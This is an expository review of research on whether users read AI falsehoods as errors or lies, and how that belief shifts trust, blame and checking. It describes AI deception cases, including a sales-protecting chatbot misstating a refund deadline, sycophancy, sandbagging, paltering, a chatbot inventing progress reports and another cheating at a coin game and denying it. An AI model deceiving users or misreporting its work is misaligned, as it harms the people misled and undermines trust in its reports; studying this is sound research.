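# Error or lie: how beliefs about machine intent shape reactions to AI falsehoods

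## What separates an AI error from an AI lie, and what can a user's reaction consist of?

AI systems sometimes make false statements. Many are errors, as when a system relies on an outdated document or generates a plausible sentence that happens to be wrong. Others come from systems whose instructions or training encourage them to mislead people. Users can seldom tell which has happened and have to guess. Researchers in psychology and human-robot interaction have run experiments on how this guess affects users' trust in the system, whom they blame, whether they check its next answer and whether they keep using it.

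In a hypothetical case, an online shop accepts returns for 30 days. On day 16, a customer asks the shop's chatbot whether it is too late to return a pair of shoes, and the chatbot answers that the deadline was 14 days. The customer keeps the shoes and finds the real deadline on the shop's website two months later.

This could have happened in two ways. In the stale-page version, the shop changed its policy in the spring and forgot to remove the old page from the documents the chatbot draws on. In the protect-sales version, the shop has instructed the chatbot to protect sales, and the chatbot has the correct deadline in its working text but gives the shorter one because that saves a sale. Loosely speaking, it "knew" the right date, though much of the dispute below is about that word. The customer reads the same sentence and loses the same amount of money in both versions.

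### Error, deception and lie

A falsehood is any false statement by an AI system, whatever its cause. An error is a falsehood that no human or machine meant to produce, as in the stale-page version. Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive.

People can deceive without lying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the examples of a feint in sport and an omission in conversation. The chatbot could also have misled the customer with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering. For example, it could have answered that most customers return shoes within 14 days. Even if this were true, it would give the customer a false belief.

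The definition of lying above is close to the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls traditional. It lacks a condition most people would expect, that the statement be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation invents a hiding place for his comrade, and the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Under the same definition, a person who believes their own false statement has not lied.

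Ordinary English speakers mostly agree on what counts as a lie, though less so in borderline cases. The linguists Coleman and Kay proposed in 1981 that the everyday concept has three criteria: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of met and unmet criteria, and asked people whether the character had lied. According to Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the speaker's belief that the statement was false was the best predictor of people's verdicts, and actual falsity was the worst. When a speaker tried to deceive with a statement that happened to be true, 70% still called it a lie.

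One of the eight stories closely resembles the stale-page case but is set in a hospital. A nurse who has just read the charts mixes them up and tells the doctor that a patient is there for an appendectomy, when he is there to have his tonsils out. The statement is false, but the nurse believes it and doesn't want to mislead anyone. If the difference between an error and a lie depends mostly on what the speaker believes, both the nurse and the chatbot made an error.

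That weighting may not hold in every language. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, gave the eight stories to Indonesian speakers, with names and details adapted, and analysed 102 sets of answers. Whether a statement was actually false mattered more to these respondents than whether the speaker believed it. Studies with Arabic and Spanish speakers had found the same pattern as in English, so Indonesian could be an exception, and a single online questionnaire is weak evidence. Still, a customer who says a chatbot "lied" may mean only that it was wrong, so a researcher who counts every use of the word as an accusation of intent could overcount them.

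### Why many researchers leave intent out

Two of the three criteria concern the speaker's mind, which makes them hard to apply to an AI system. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews the disagreement over whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Some philosophers think the models have the right kind of causal connection to the world, while others hold that they learn only patterns in the form of language. Few researchers want to have to settle this question before studying misleading output.

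Many researchers define AI deception by what the system does. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, counts any signal as deception if it leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system, whether or not there is anything like an intention behind it. This purely behavioural definition is looser than "causing a false belief on purpose". It is useful in practice because a falsehood can cost a customer money whether or not the system intended to deceive.

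Jones and Bergen point out that a behavioural definition, if broad enough, fails to separate random falsehoods from systematic ones. They propose a narrower term, *strategic deception*, for cases where the misleading output depends on rewards or instructions. A strategically deceptive system can produce the true answer when rewards or instructions favour it, and produces the false one selectively. One way to test the refund case is to delete the instruction to protect sales and ask again. If the chatbot still answers 14 days, the old page is probably the cause; if it now answers 30, the falsehood depended on the instruction.

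Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a toy example to show why some such test is necessary. A program flips two coins. The first determines whether it outputs a plan to trade on insider information, and the second whether it outputs a plan to admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, the program outputs a plan to trade and conceal the trade. A method based only on the outcome labels those runs deceitful, even though nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

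Even a falsehood that depends on an incentive can arise through more than one mechanism. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how its body looks. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make the opponent think. One can tell the dog from the poker player by watching what happens when the target is plainly sceptical. A dog that keeps whining at a doubtful owner is probably acting out of habit. Similarly, if the customer writes that she has the current policy open in another window, a chatbot with a trained habit of quoting short deadlines would presumably quote 14 days again, while one whose output depends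 on what the customer can be made to believe would change its answer.

Other researchers object that even this careful vocabulary implies more of a mind than anyone has demonstrated. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that the phrase "strategic deception" encourages readers to infer an intention to deceive and to treat behaviour in one particular setting as a trait of the model. They prefer to describe the model as playing a role. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, similarly compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage tells us little about what the actor wants.

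This objection seems right about the wording, but it weakens the measurements less. The statement "The answer changes when the sales instruction is removed" contains no mental terms and can be checked. Giving up intentional language entirely would also make it hard to state the worry about strategic deception, which, as Smith and colleagues note, is a worry about what a system believes and wants.

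The source of a purpose also matters. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote. The listener is deceived, but the strategy belongs to whoever wrote the script. In the protect-sales version, the shop supplied the goal, so the customer has at least two possible deceivers to consider, the shop and the model.

The dispute over whether chatbots can lie matters less for research on users than it may seem, because these experiments vary or measure *perceived intent*, the user's belief that the system meant to say something false or put another goal first. A customer can be convinced that a chatbot lied even if no chatbot can lie, and that conviction will still have effects.

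### How people come to see a mind in a machine

The customer cannot delete instructions or run probes, so she has to interpret the one sentence on her screen. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to illustrate the available methods. A player who takes the *design stance* predicts the computer's moves from how it was built, assuming that each part works as designed. A player who takes the *intentional stance* treats the computer as a rational agent with information and goals, and works out which move would be sensible given them. There is also a *physical stance*, which predicts from the state of the hardware and which people mostly keep for breakdowns, such as an unplugged machine. Dennett held that the choice between stances is pragmatic, so nobody has to decide whether the computer really has beliefs. The intentional stance is the one that works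 against a good chess program, and the same person can return to the design stance to rewrite the code.

In the refund case, a customer who takes the design stance might think "it must be reading an old page", while one who takes the intentional stance might think "it wants me to keep the shoes". The two stances don't always match verdicts of error and deceit, because "it thinks the deadline is 14 days" is an intentional description of an honest mistake. Dennett allowed for this, since the information people ascribe to a system may include misinformation. To suspect a lie, the customer has to take the intentional stance and ascribe to the system both knowledge of the right date and a goal that the wrong date serves.

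Ascribing a goal and a belief to a language model is guesswork even for specialists. Smith and colleagues write that with an animal we can usually assume the goal (food, safety, a mate) and infer the belief from what the animal does, but with a language model both are uncertain. If the model only converses, there are also no actions to compare with its words. If the chatbot could process returns and had entered "eligible until day 30" in the shop's records while telling the customer 14, the entry would be much better evidence of its belief than the statement alone.

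A person either takes the intentional stance or doesn't, but judgements about minds come in degrees and, as Theriault and Young (2014) observe, seem to need more than one dimension. The standard evidence comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, in which Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people about 18 mental capacities in characters including a baby, a robot and God. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, 2,399 people compared the characters in pairs. Their answers varied along two dimensions. *Experience* is the perceived capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain, pride and embarrassment. *Agency* is the perceived capacity to plan, choose and act on goals, and is associated with self-control, memory and thought. Some later researchers have argued for one, three or five dimensions, but most work on AI uses these two.

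People credit AI systems with more agency than experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate AI systems, animals, objects and other entities from 0 to 100 on questions such as how far each can make plans and work towards goals, or feel physical or emotional pain. The AI systems received low to moderate scores for agency and very low ones for experience; participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. This gap matters after a falsehood because people grant machines some of the planning that lying requires but little of the feeling that being sorry requires.

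### What a reaction can consist of

"Loss of trust" is used loosely for several reactions, and studies that seem to disagree have sometimes measured different ones. The table lists five of these reactions separately.

| Outcome | What it is | How studies usually measure it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | A judgement of how able, well-meaning and principled the system is | Agreement with statements about the system | "It muddles dates", or "it works for the shop" |
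| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does or says | Questionnaire | Being prepared, or not, to let money ride on its next answer |
| Blame | How much fault a person assigns, and to whom | Rating scale | Fault goes to the chatbot, the shop, the software's maker or the customer herself |
| Vigilance | How readily a user doubts and checks | Questionnaire, or a record of checks | Opening the policy page before believing a date |
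| Reliance | What a user does with the advice | Behaviour | Asking the chatbot again, or phoning the shop |

Most researchers divide trustworthiness into three parts, following a model by Mayer and colleagues, and this division matters a good deal for the difference between error and lie. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues define the parts in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, a 2025 experiment. *Ability* is having the skills and knowledge for the task. *Benevolence* is having motives and priorities in line with those of the person who trusts. *Integrity* is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. They asked participants, among other things, whether a partner was competent, would act in the participant's best interest and was honest.

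On the face of it, the stale page should lower the chatbot's ability score. The sales instruction should lower its scores for benevolence and integrity but not ability, since misstating a date to protect sales can show competence. Some researchers think benevolence and integrity are the wrong words for a machine and use performance, process and purpose instead. Kox and colleagues keep the human terms for both kinds of partner because, they argue, robots are gaining authority to make decisions.

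The five outcomes also don't always change together in one person. A customer may lose trust in a chatbot she thinks is dishonest but rely on it as much as before because the shop has no telephone line. Another customer may blame only the shop but still check every date the chatbot gives her from then on.

### How the experiments work

Researchers usually study these changes in four steps: they build trust, break it, try to repair it and measure it again. Kox and colleagues did this in a video game. Each of 44 students scouted an area for enemy troops behind a virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, whose job was to detect explosives. An experimenter in the next room secretly steered the robot, which is known as the Wizard of Oz method. After the partner had led them safely past one explosive, participants filled in the trustworthiness questionnaire. Then a harmless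 but startling charge went off a few metres ahead, and they filled it in again. The partner then gave its account of what had happened, and participants filled in the questionnaire a third time.

Every participant heard two accounts from the partner, one on each of two missions. In one, the partner said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had recommended the quickest route because time was short. The drop from the first questionnaire to the second measures the damage, and any rise from the second to the third measures the repair. No mission went without an account, so part of a rise could come from another stretch of walking without an explosion. The comparison between the two accounts is therefore more reliable than the size of either recovery.

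Researchers commonly compare four repair strategies:

- **Apology:** the system accepts responsibility and expresses regret. "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong deadline."
- **Denial:** the system rejects responsibility, by disputing the failure or by placing the fault elsewhere. "The shop gave me that date."
- **Promise:** the system commits itself to doing better. "From now on I will check the current policy before I quote a deadline."
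- **Explanation:** the system gives the reasons for what it did. "I was reading last year's policy."

Real messages tend to mix these strategies. The sensor account in the military game began with "I failed to advise you correctly", which is partly an apology. Explanation is also the strategy that bears most directly on perceived intent, because it gives the user a reason for the falsehood. This can backfire because, as Kox and colleagues note, an explanation may reveal that the partner was unable or unwilling to help. The explanation may also be false. A chatbot that deliberately misstated the deadline to save a sale could later blame an outdated page.

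How far a result applies to the customer with the shoes depends on the study's setting. Many studies use vignettes, short written stories that participants judge. Kneer's vignette describes a hotel receptionist, human or robot, and states what the receptionist thinks and what it then says to a guest. Because the researcher has full control over the belief and the falsehood, vignettes are the best way to find out what people count as a lie or how much blame they assign. But the reader has lost nothing and is told what the speaker believes, which a real user never gets to know.

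In games, participants experience the failure themselves, and some games let researchers record behaviour as well as opinions. Researchers could measure changes in perceived trustworthiness in the military game, but not changes in reliance, because participants had orders to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it. Games also script the failure and make it obvious, whereas a wrong refund deadline looks the same as a right one.

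Only conversations with a working chatbot require the user to notice the falsehood unaided, decide whether to check it and form a view of its cause. Measures of vigilance and reliance are therefore most informative in this setting, but the researcher has less control. Some participants never notice the falsehood, and others suspect that the experimenter is tricking them. A participant who stops using the chatbot may have concluded that it is dishonest, or only that it makes mistakes with dates.

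## Do people think that a machine can lie?

In 2021, Kneer used a story about a hotel receptionist to show that people are about as willing to call a robot a liar as a human when they are told what the robot believes. It is less clear what people conclude when they see only a chatbot's false statement, but interviews from 2025 suggest that they often don't consider it a lie.

### The receptionist

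Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. After he removed those who failed a check, answered implausibly fast or were not native English speakers, 333 remained.

Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ken, who works at the reception desk of a London hotel. Ken is either a person who has worked there for several years or an advanced AI robot that can make its own decisions. When a guest asks to speak to the manager, Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, but says she is not in the hotel. In two versions she is in her office, so the reply is false. In the other two she has gone out on errands without Ken knowing, so the reply happens to be true.

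Participants answered yes or no to whether Ken had lied, had intended to deceive the guest and had actually deceived him. They also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7.

| Share answering yes | Human, reply false | Robot, reply false | Human, reply true by accident | Robot, reply true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | about 83% | about 85% | about 97% | about 78% |

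The intent percentages are approximate, because Kneer shows them only in a graph and these values follow from his regression coefficients.

When the reply was false, participants were about equally likely to say that the robot and the human had lied. When it was true by accident, fewer said so of the robot (64%) than of the human (75%), but the difference could easily be chance (p = .125). Fewer than a fifth thought that an accidentally true reply had deceived the guest, so many participants must have thought that the speaker had lied without deceiving the guest. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human. They blamed both less when the reply turned out to be true, although the speaker had done the same thing with the same aim.

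Judgments of the robot and the human differed in one case, when the reply was accidentally true. Almost everyone thought the human had meant to deceive, while roughly four in five thought the robot had. Perhaps readers take a false reply as a sign of purpose, and without that sign some hesitate to attribute a purpose to a robot. That would not explain why more readers thought the human meant to deceive when the reply was true than when it was false, so it may be unwise to rely much on this result.

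In the false versions, about 10% more participants said that Ken lied than said that he intended to deceive. A reviewer of Kneer's paper suggested that some readers saw an "indifferent lie", in which the speaker says something he believes is false without much caring whether the listener is deceived. Ken, for example, may just want the guest to go away. If so, people use the word "lie" a little more broadly than the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive.

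The participants probably meant their answers about Ken literally, unlike people who say that a car doesn't want to start. Kneer cites earlier work, on morally charged stories, that gave people the option of putting "knowledge" in scare quotes when ascribing it to an AI system. Most ascribed knowledge without the quotes, though the participants who judged Ken weren't given that option. People also don't ascribe mental states to machines in every setting. In another study he cites, participants accepted that a machine's painting could be art but would not say that the machine had wanted to make a painting.

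The more serious limit is that readers are told that Ken *thinks* the manager is in her office. English speakers decide whether something is a lie mostly by what the speaker believes, and Kneer's readers didn't have to infer that belief. Even readers who doubt that robots think had in effect agreed to suppose that this one does. The experiment therefore shows that most people don't rule out lying just because the speaker is a machine, but not how often they would attribute such a belief to a machine without being told.

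### The hotel in the volcano

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) put participants in a position closer to the customer's. Banks interviewed 28 people over Zoom and showed them seven mock conversations in ChatGPT's interface, each meant to depict a different kind of wrongdoing. In the dishonesty conversation, a user asks for help with a holiday in Hawaii. The chatbot recommends a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and a rare species of flying dog that sometimes brings people gifts, and no narrator explains what the chatbot "thinks".

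Fifteen of the 28 called this bad behaviour. Four, who had missed that the details were untrue, called it good, and nine had mixed feelings, some because they found it funny. Banks sorted the criticisms into themes. The most common, with 19 mentions, was untruth without intent, which Banks labels hallucination. Deception, which included any talk of lying, misleading or making things up, had seven mentions.

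These counts are of remarks, not people. According to Banks's list of who made them, the seven remarks about deception came from five participants, all of whom also made remarks that Banks categorized under hallucination. The interviewees therefore did not divide into those who saw an error and those who saw a lie. Some described the same conversation both ways, which a yes-or-no question would have hidden.

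Two other participants objected to how the chatbot responded when the user challenged it. One felt that it was making fun of her for asking whether the places were real, and the other said that it seemed to be "gaslighting" the user (manipulating someone into doubting their own judgement). Banks counts these as complaints about manner, but they also suggest some perceived intent, so seven mentions may be an undercount.

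In another of the seven conversations, the chatbot proposes a coin-toss game to a user who has no subscription. She gets another answer if she wins and donates to an AI welfare charity if she loses. The chatbot wins three times in a row and denies cheating. Banks counted 20 mentions of subterfuge, such as trickery, manipulation and cheating, from 13 participants discussing this conversation, and found further remarks about lying and false pretences under another theme. The same interviewees were evidently willing to describe a chatbot as deceitful, but they did so much less when the falsehood was about flying dogs.

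A likely reason is that a coin toss has a winner, while lying about a flying dog would serve no obvious goal. The refund deadline also offers a motive, because a shorter one saves the shop money. If motive explains the difference, the customer with the shoes should be more suspicious than Banks's participants were about Hawaii. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because the two scenarios compared differ in many ways and a single analyst did the sorting.

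Several other differences could help explain why Kneer's readers saw lies where most of Banks's remarks described errors:

- Kneer asked directly whether Ken had lied. Banks asked what was happening and whether it was good or bad, so an accusation of lying had to come from the participant.
- Ken's reply is plausible and would fool a guest. The volcano hotel is so absurd that several interviewees assumed the user was in on the joke.
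- Ken has a name and a job, and the story says that the robot can take its own decisions. Banks's participants saw a screenshot of a familiar product and knew that the conversation was invented.
- By 2025 the public had heard a great deal about chatbots that "hallucinate". Kneer's participants in 2021 had no such ready-made explanation for a talking receptionist.

Neither study shows how much each of these contributes. Repeating Kneer's experiment without the sentence about what Ken thinks would answer part of the question. Readers would probably still infer the human's belief, since the story also mentions that Ken knows the manager's Monday routine. If they inferred the robot's belief less often, the gap would show how much of Kneer's result depends on the narrator stating the belief.

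### What users call it outside an experiment

People accuse chatbots of lying in ordinary use, often enough that TechRadar's *Is ChatGPT lying to you?* quotes an expert on why the word is wrong. *How deep does AI deception really go?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes how a user asked a chatbot for a program file it could not make and received invented progress reports, timelines and links. The user then posted a confession that the chatbot had generated, which included the line "it doesn't matter why I said it".

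The confession is poor evidence of how the falsehoods arose, because chatbots tend to agree with whatever a user suggests. Some users probably do share the line's view that a false statement is a lie if it has the effect of one, though Coleman and Kay's respondents mostly judged otherwise.

It is hard to tell how common such accusations are, because surveys tend to choose the words for respondents. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* describes its questions as being about "hallucinations", which it defines as giving incorrect information or making it up entirely. The title refers to people who look up facts with AI every day and say they have never come across a hallucination. A respondent who thinks of these falsehoods as lies would give the same answer as one who thinks of them as errors.

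*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their experiences with hallucinations had affected their trust. For 49% nothing had changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group had never heard of hallucinations and seem to have lost trust during the survey itself, when it introduced the term and showed them an example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given now made them "feel insecure".

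Users' own explanations are a better guide. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's comments on three kinds of falsehood. About 11% of comments on ordinary factual falsehoods attributed them to missing or outdated knowledge, and about 12% to the user's input. For biased answers, people mentioned faulty programming and training data. After a hallucination, a fifth of comments accepted that AI can make mistakes, while nearly 18% expressed distrust. These people mostly reasoned about how the system was built, which is Dennett's design stance. But an apology presents a falsehood as a mistake, so we would expect few accusations of lying in a study of apologies.

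The available evidence suggests that users sometimes see chatbot falsehoods as lies, but they seem to explain them more readily as errors, at least when nobody obviously gains from the falsehood.

### Lie, hallucination or bullshit

Writers on AI have argued since 2023 about which word the public should use for AI falsehoods. They disagree partly about what chatbots are and partly about how the word should help the people who hear it.

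In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) agrees with his critics that language models have no intentions. He still prefers the word "lie" because science fiction has taught people to expect computers that are never wrong, and new users need to unlearn this quickly. The warning "ChatGPT will lie to you" is only five words long, while an accurate one would require psychiatric terms and would presumably lose the listener's attention. He thinks people can learn later that the machine has no mind.

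Even judged only on effectiveness, Willison's claim could be wrong. A person who believes that a source lies tends to look for motives. Such a user might check a refund deadline, where the shop has something to gain, but accept a wrong boiling point because nobody profits from it. Errors can turn up anywhere, so a warning about errors may prompt broader checking than a warning about lies. On the other hand, people may stop reading a notice like "it makes mistakes". Both guesses are plausible, and Willison offers no data to decide between them.

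He also started from a fairly unusual kind of falsehood. He had been reading about *sycophancy*, where a model's answers flatter the user's stated beliefs, and *sandbagging*, which in the work he quotes means that a model endorses common misconceptions more often when the user seems less educated. In both cases the falsehood varies with the listener. Such falsehoods are closer than invented citations to what Jones and Bergen call strategic deception, and "lie" suits them better.

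"Hallucination" is the established word for AI falsehoods, but it has many critics. In medicine it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing. Some doctors therefore prefer "confabulation", the term for a false memory that a person produces unknowingly to fill a gap. Vannacci (2026) makes this case in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal. A psychiatrist quoted in AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?* adds that the change would avoid further stigmatizing people who hallucinate. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) objects to both words because they imply a malfunction, whereas a language model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones.

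Researchers also define "hallucination" in different ways. The definitions collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) range from any non-factual statement to a confident response without justification in the training data. The chatbot that read last year's returns policy hallucinated under the first definition, but probably not under one that requires invention, because the 14 days were on the page. *New sources of inaccuracy*, which keeps the term as a research category, mentions a similar real case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, which led to a legal dispute.

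Few people defend the word "hallucination" on principle, but there is a practical case for it because its common meaning may no longer be the clinical one. Banks uses it for untruth without intent, and a TechRadar heading contrasts "hallucinations" with "lies" without explaining the difference. If readers take the word to mean an unintended falsehood, it marks the distinction that matters here. It is misleading when people apply it to a falsehood that an instruction produced, as in the version of the refund story where the shop told the chatbot to protect sales.

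The case for calling chatbot output "bullshit" uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical definition of the word. A liar cares what the truth is because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's followers argue that chatbots are indifferent to truth in this sense whether or not they have minds. They say that a chatbot without intentions doesn't intend to tell the truth, and that if it has something like intentions, its training aimed them at producing convincing text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a further distinction between *soft* bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth, and *hard* bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's motives. Only hard bullshit requires a mind, or at least a designer with an agenda, so someone who thinks chatbots have no intentions can still accuse them of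 soft bullshit.

The argument that language models are indifferent to truth relies heavily on how their training begins. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "bullshit generators" among the slogans that began as limited arguments and turned into general theories of what these systems are. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on human preferences, and a finished product may also look up documents and use other software. Whether the result is indifferent to truth depends on the particular product. A shop's chatbot that gives a wrong answer because it faithfully repeats an outdated source is a poor example of such indifference.

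*Machine Bullshit* gives some reason to treat indifference to truth as a matter of degree. It measures this indifference and finds more of it in models trained on human feedback. In particular, these models produced more paltering, which is the use of true but misleading statements and which neither "lie" nor "hallucination" describes. The finding supports using the word "bullshit" for the effects of certain training methods. It fits less well with the slogan that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, since if training can increase indifference, it could presumably also reduce it.

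Another complaint is that the wrong word protects the company from blame. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* argues that "hallucination" shifts blame to the software and makes a predictable failure sound like a charming quirk. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* also ties the choice of word to blame. But "lie" and "bullshit" have the same weakness when the chatbot is the subject of the sentence, because "the chatbot lied about the deadline" leaves out the shop just as "the chatbot hallucinated" does.

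Others would rather avoid these metaphors. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting". United Nations University suggests replacements such as "factual inconsistency". Plain terms avoid implying that a chatbot has a mind, but users may still see one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a pattern. They call this *linguistic pareidolia* and note that it may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer. If they are right, a customer could read "factual inconsistency" in the help pages and still feel that the chatbot had tricked her.

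Some theorists deny that a chatbot can lie, for reasons that have little to do with false statements. Black (2024), in *Can AI Lie?*, argues from psychoanalysis that human lying is part of social life, as when people ask about a colleague's weekend without caring about the answer, and that chatbots have no part in this. Black also discusses the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's remark that a chatbot lies even when it honestly states that it has no opinions, because it is speaking as if it were a person. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* describes a similar dispute among robotics researchers over whether a robot that displays emotions it doesn't have is deceiving anyone. These debates concern possible deception about what the machine is, while the customer's complaint is about a date, so her case does not depend on their outcome.

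*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses separate labels for different kinds of falsehood, whereas much of the dispute over terminology assumes that one label must cover them all. The paper reserves "lying" for cases where the model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one, either because someone told it to mislead or because misleading serves another goal. One example is a model playing a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what. The paper measures lying as one minus the probability that the model answers truthfully under such an incentive, on questions to which it knows the answer. It uses "hallucination" for wrong answers given without that incentive.

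This behavioural definition correctly classifies both chatbots in the refund story. The one that protected sales lied in this sense, and the one that read an old page did not. A user who hears that chatbots lie, or that they hallucinate, learns about one of these possibilities and may forget the other.

### Does the word change the reaction?

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether people react differently to a chatbot's falsehood when it is called a lie, a hallucination or an error, although nearly everyone in the dispute makes predictions about this. The obvious experiment would show everyone the same falsehood, vary the label, and measure trust, blame and how often people check the chatbot's answers.

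The closest evidence concerns how grammar affects judgments of responsibility. Technology companies often make their products the subject of active verbs, as when Google says its Gemini model can "understand" and "explain". In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor compared descriptions that present an AI system as an agent with descriptions that present it as an instrument. In the refund case, the contrast would be between "the chatbot misquoted the deadline" and "the shop misquoted the deadline through its chatbot". Participants with little experience of AI assigned the system more responsibility when the text presented it as an agent (p = .032), but those with more experience did not.

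Wording can therefore shift how people judge an AI system, even when it contains no accusation. The effect was statistically modest, appeared in only one group, and was on judgements of responsibility rather than on trust or checking. "Lie" and "hallucinate" also differ in more than grammar, since a chatbot can be the subject of either verb but only "lie" implies that it had a purpose. Lin cites national surveys in which the metaphors people use for AI are linked to their trust in it and willingness to adopt it, but people who distrust AI may choose harsher metaphors.

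The difference between experienced and inexperienced participants matters for Willison's proposal because the new users he wants to warn may be the most likely to take the word "lie" literally.

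## Does a falsehood cost more trust when it looks deliberate?

People probably lose more trust in a system when its falsehood looks deliberate, at least in the sense that they judge it to be less well-meaning and principled. The evidence comes from a handful of small experiments with robots, some of which tested a risky decision or a broken promise instead of a false statement. It is less clear how much people's behaviour changes.

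To isolate the effect of perceived intent, an experiment has to keep the falsehood and its consequences the same and vary only what people believe about the cause. Studies of deceptive robots often don't do this. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reviews 16 experiments on how people respond to deceptive robots (HRI is human-robot interaction). In one of them, participants trusted a robot less if it deliberately gave them wrong suggestions in a memory card game. But a robot that gave equally wrong suggestions by accident might have lost just as much trust. The customer with the shoes would be unhappy with her chatbot even if she knew it had read an old page, so an experiment needs to measure how much more trust it loses if she thinks it was protecting sales.

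### One explosion, two explanations

The military game that Kox and colleagues ran comes closest to this design. After the explosion, the partner blames a weak sensor on one mission and its own choice of the quickest route on the other. These are the participants' average ratings of the partner on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Partner's account | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
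|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Sensor failed | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Chose the faster route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Sensor failed | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Chose the faster route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Sensor failed | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Chose the faster route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Just after the explosion, participants had not yet heard why it happened, and their ratings hardly differed between the two missions. Ratings of ability had fallen about twice as far as those of benevolence or integrity. Without an explanation, participants seem to have treated the explosion mainly as a failure of skill. This fits the interviews about the volcano hotel, in which people more often described a chatbot's false answer as an error than as deception.

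Ratings of benevolence and integrity then returned almost to their starting levels after the sensor account. After the route account, benevolence fell even further than it had after the explosion, and integrity barely moved. The final gap in benevolence was 1.1 points, more than the typical spread between participants. The explosion was the same in both cases, so most of this gap presumably comes from what the partner said about it.

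Ability ratings recovered at least as well after the sensor account as after the route account. Kox and colleagues had predicted that the route account would do more to restore them, because a deliberate decision, unlike a weak sensor, implies competence. One reason for the result may be that participants separated the partner from its equipment. One participant wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect", as if the sensors were not part of the robot. A customer might be similarly lenient with a chatbot that had read an outdated page, since she could blame the shop for the page and still think the chatbot had read it competently.

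Participants also liked the partner less after the route account, but they did not think it less intelligent. The difference in their willingness to take it on another mission was not statistically significant. With only 44 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, particularly for the robot, which scored 3.2 after the sensor account and 2.5 after the route account. Still, people can think worse of a partner's motives and be willing to work with it.

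#### Human and robot partners

Kox and colleagues expected people to judge the robot partner more harshly than the human one for an error, and the human partner more harshly for a bad choice. They based this on earlier research, such as a series of experiments by Hidalgo and others in which people generally judged humans by their intentions and machines by their results.

The military game showed no such difference. Final benevolence ratings were 2.7 for both partners after the route account and 3.8 for both after the sensor account. People appear to judge a robot's motives much as they judge a person's.

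This is weak evidence that they always do so. Each group had only 22 people, and both partners were video game characters whom the participants could hear but not answer. Participants rated the human only a little more human-like than the robot (2.7 against 2.2 out of 5). Kox and colleagues suggest that meeting a physical robot, which visibly has nothing to lose from an explosion, could change the result.

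#### How far the result carries over to lies

Kox and colleagues intended the risky choice described in the route account to be understandable. They object to experiments with greedy or malicious robots, arguing that real robots have no such motives and that a machine that puts the team before one member isn't being underhanded. They even avoided a common trust questionnaire because it asks whether "the system is deceptive".

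The choice does match part of the definition of perceived intent, because the partner put another goal ahead of the participant's safety. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that it also involves a hint of deception, since the partner revealed only halfway through the mission that safety was not its first priority, and people may see such silence as dishonest. The researchers suspect that this is partly why integrity did not recover.

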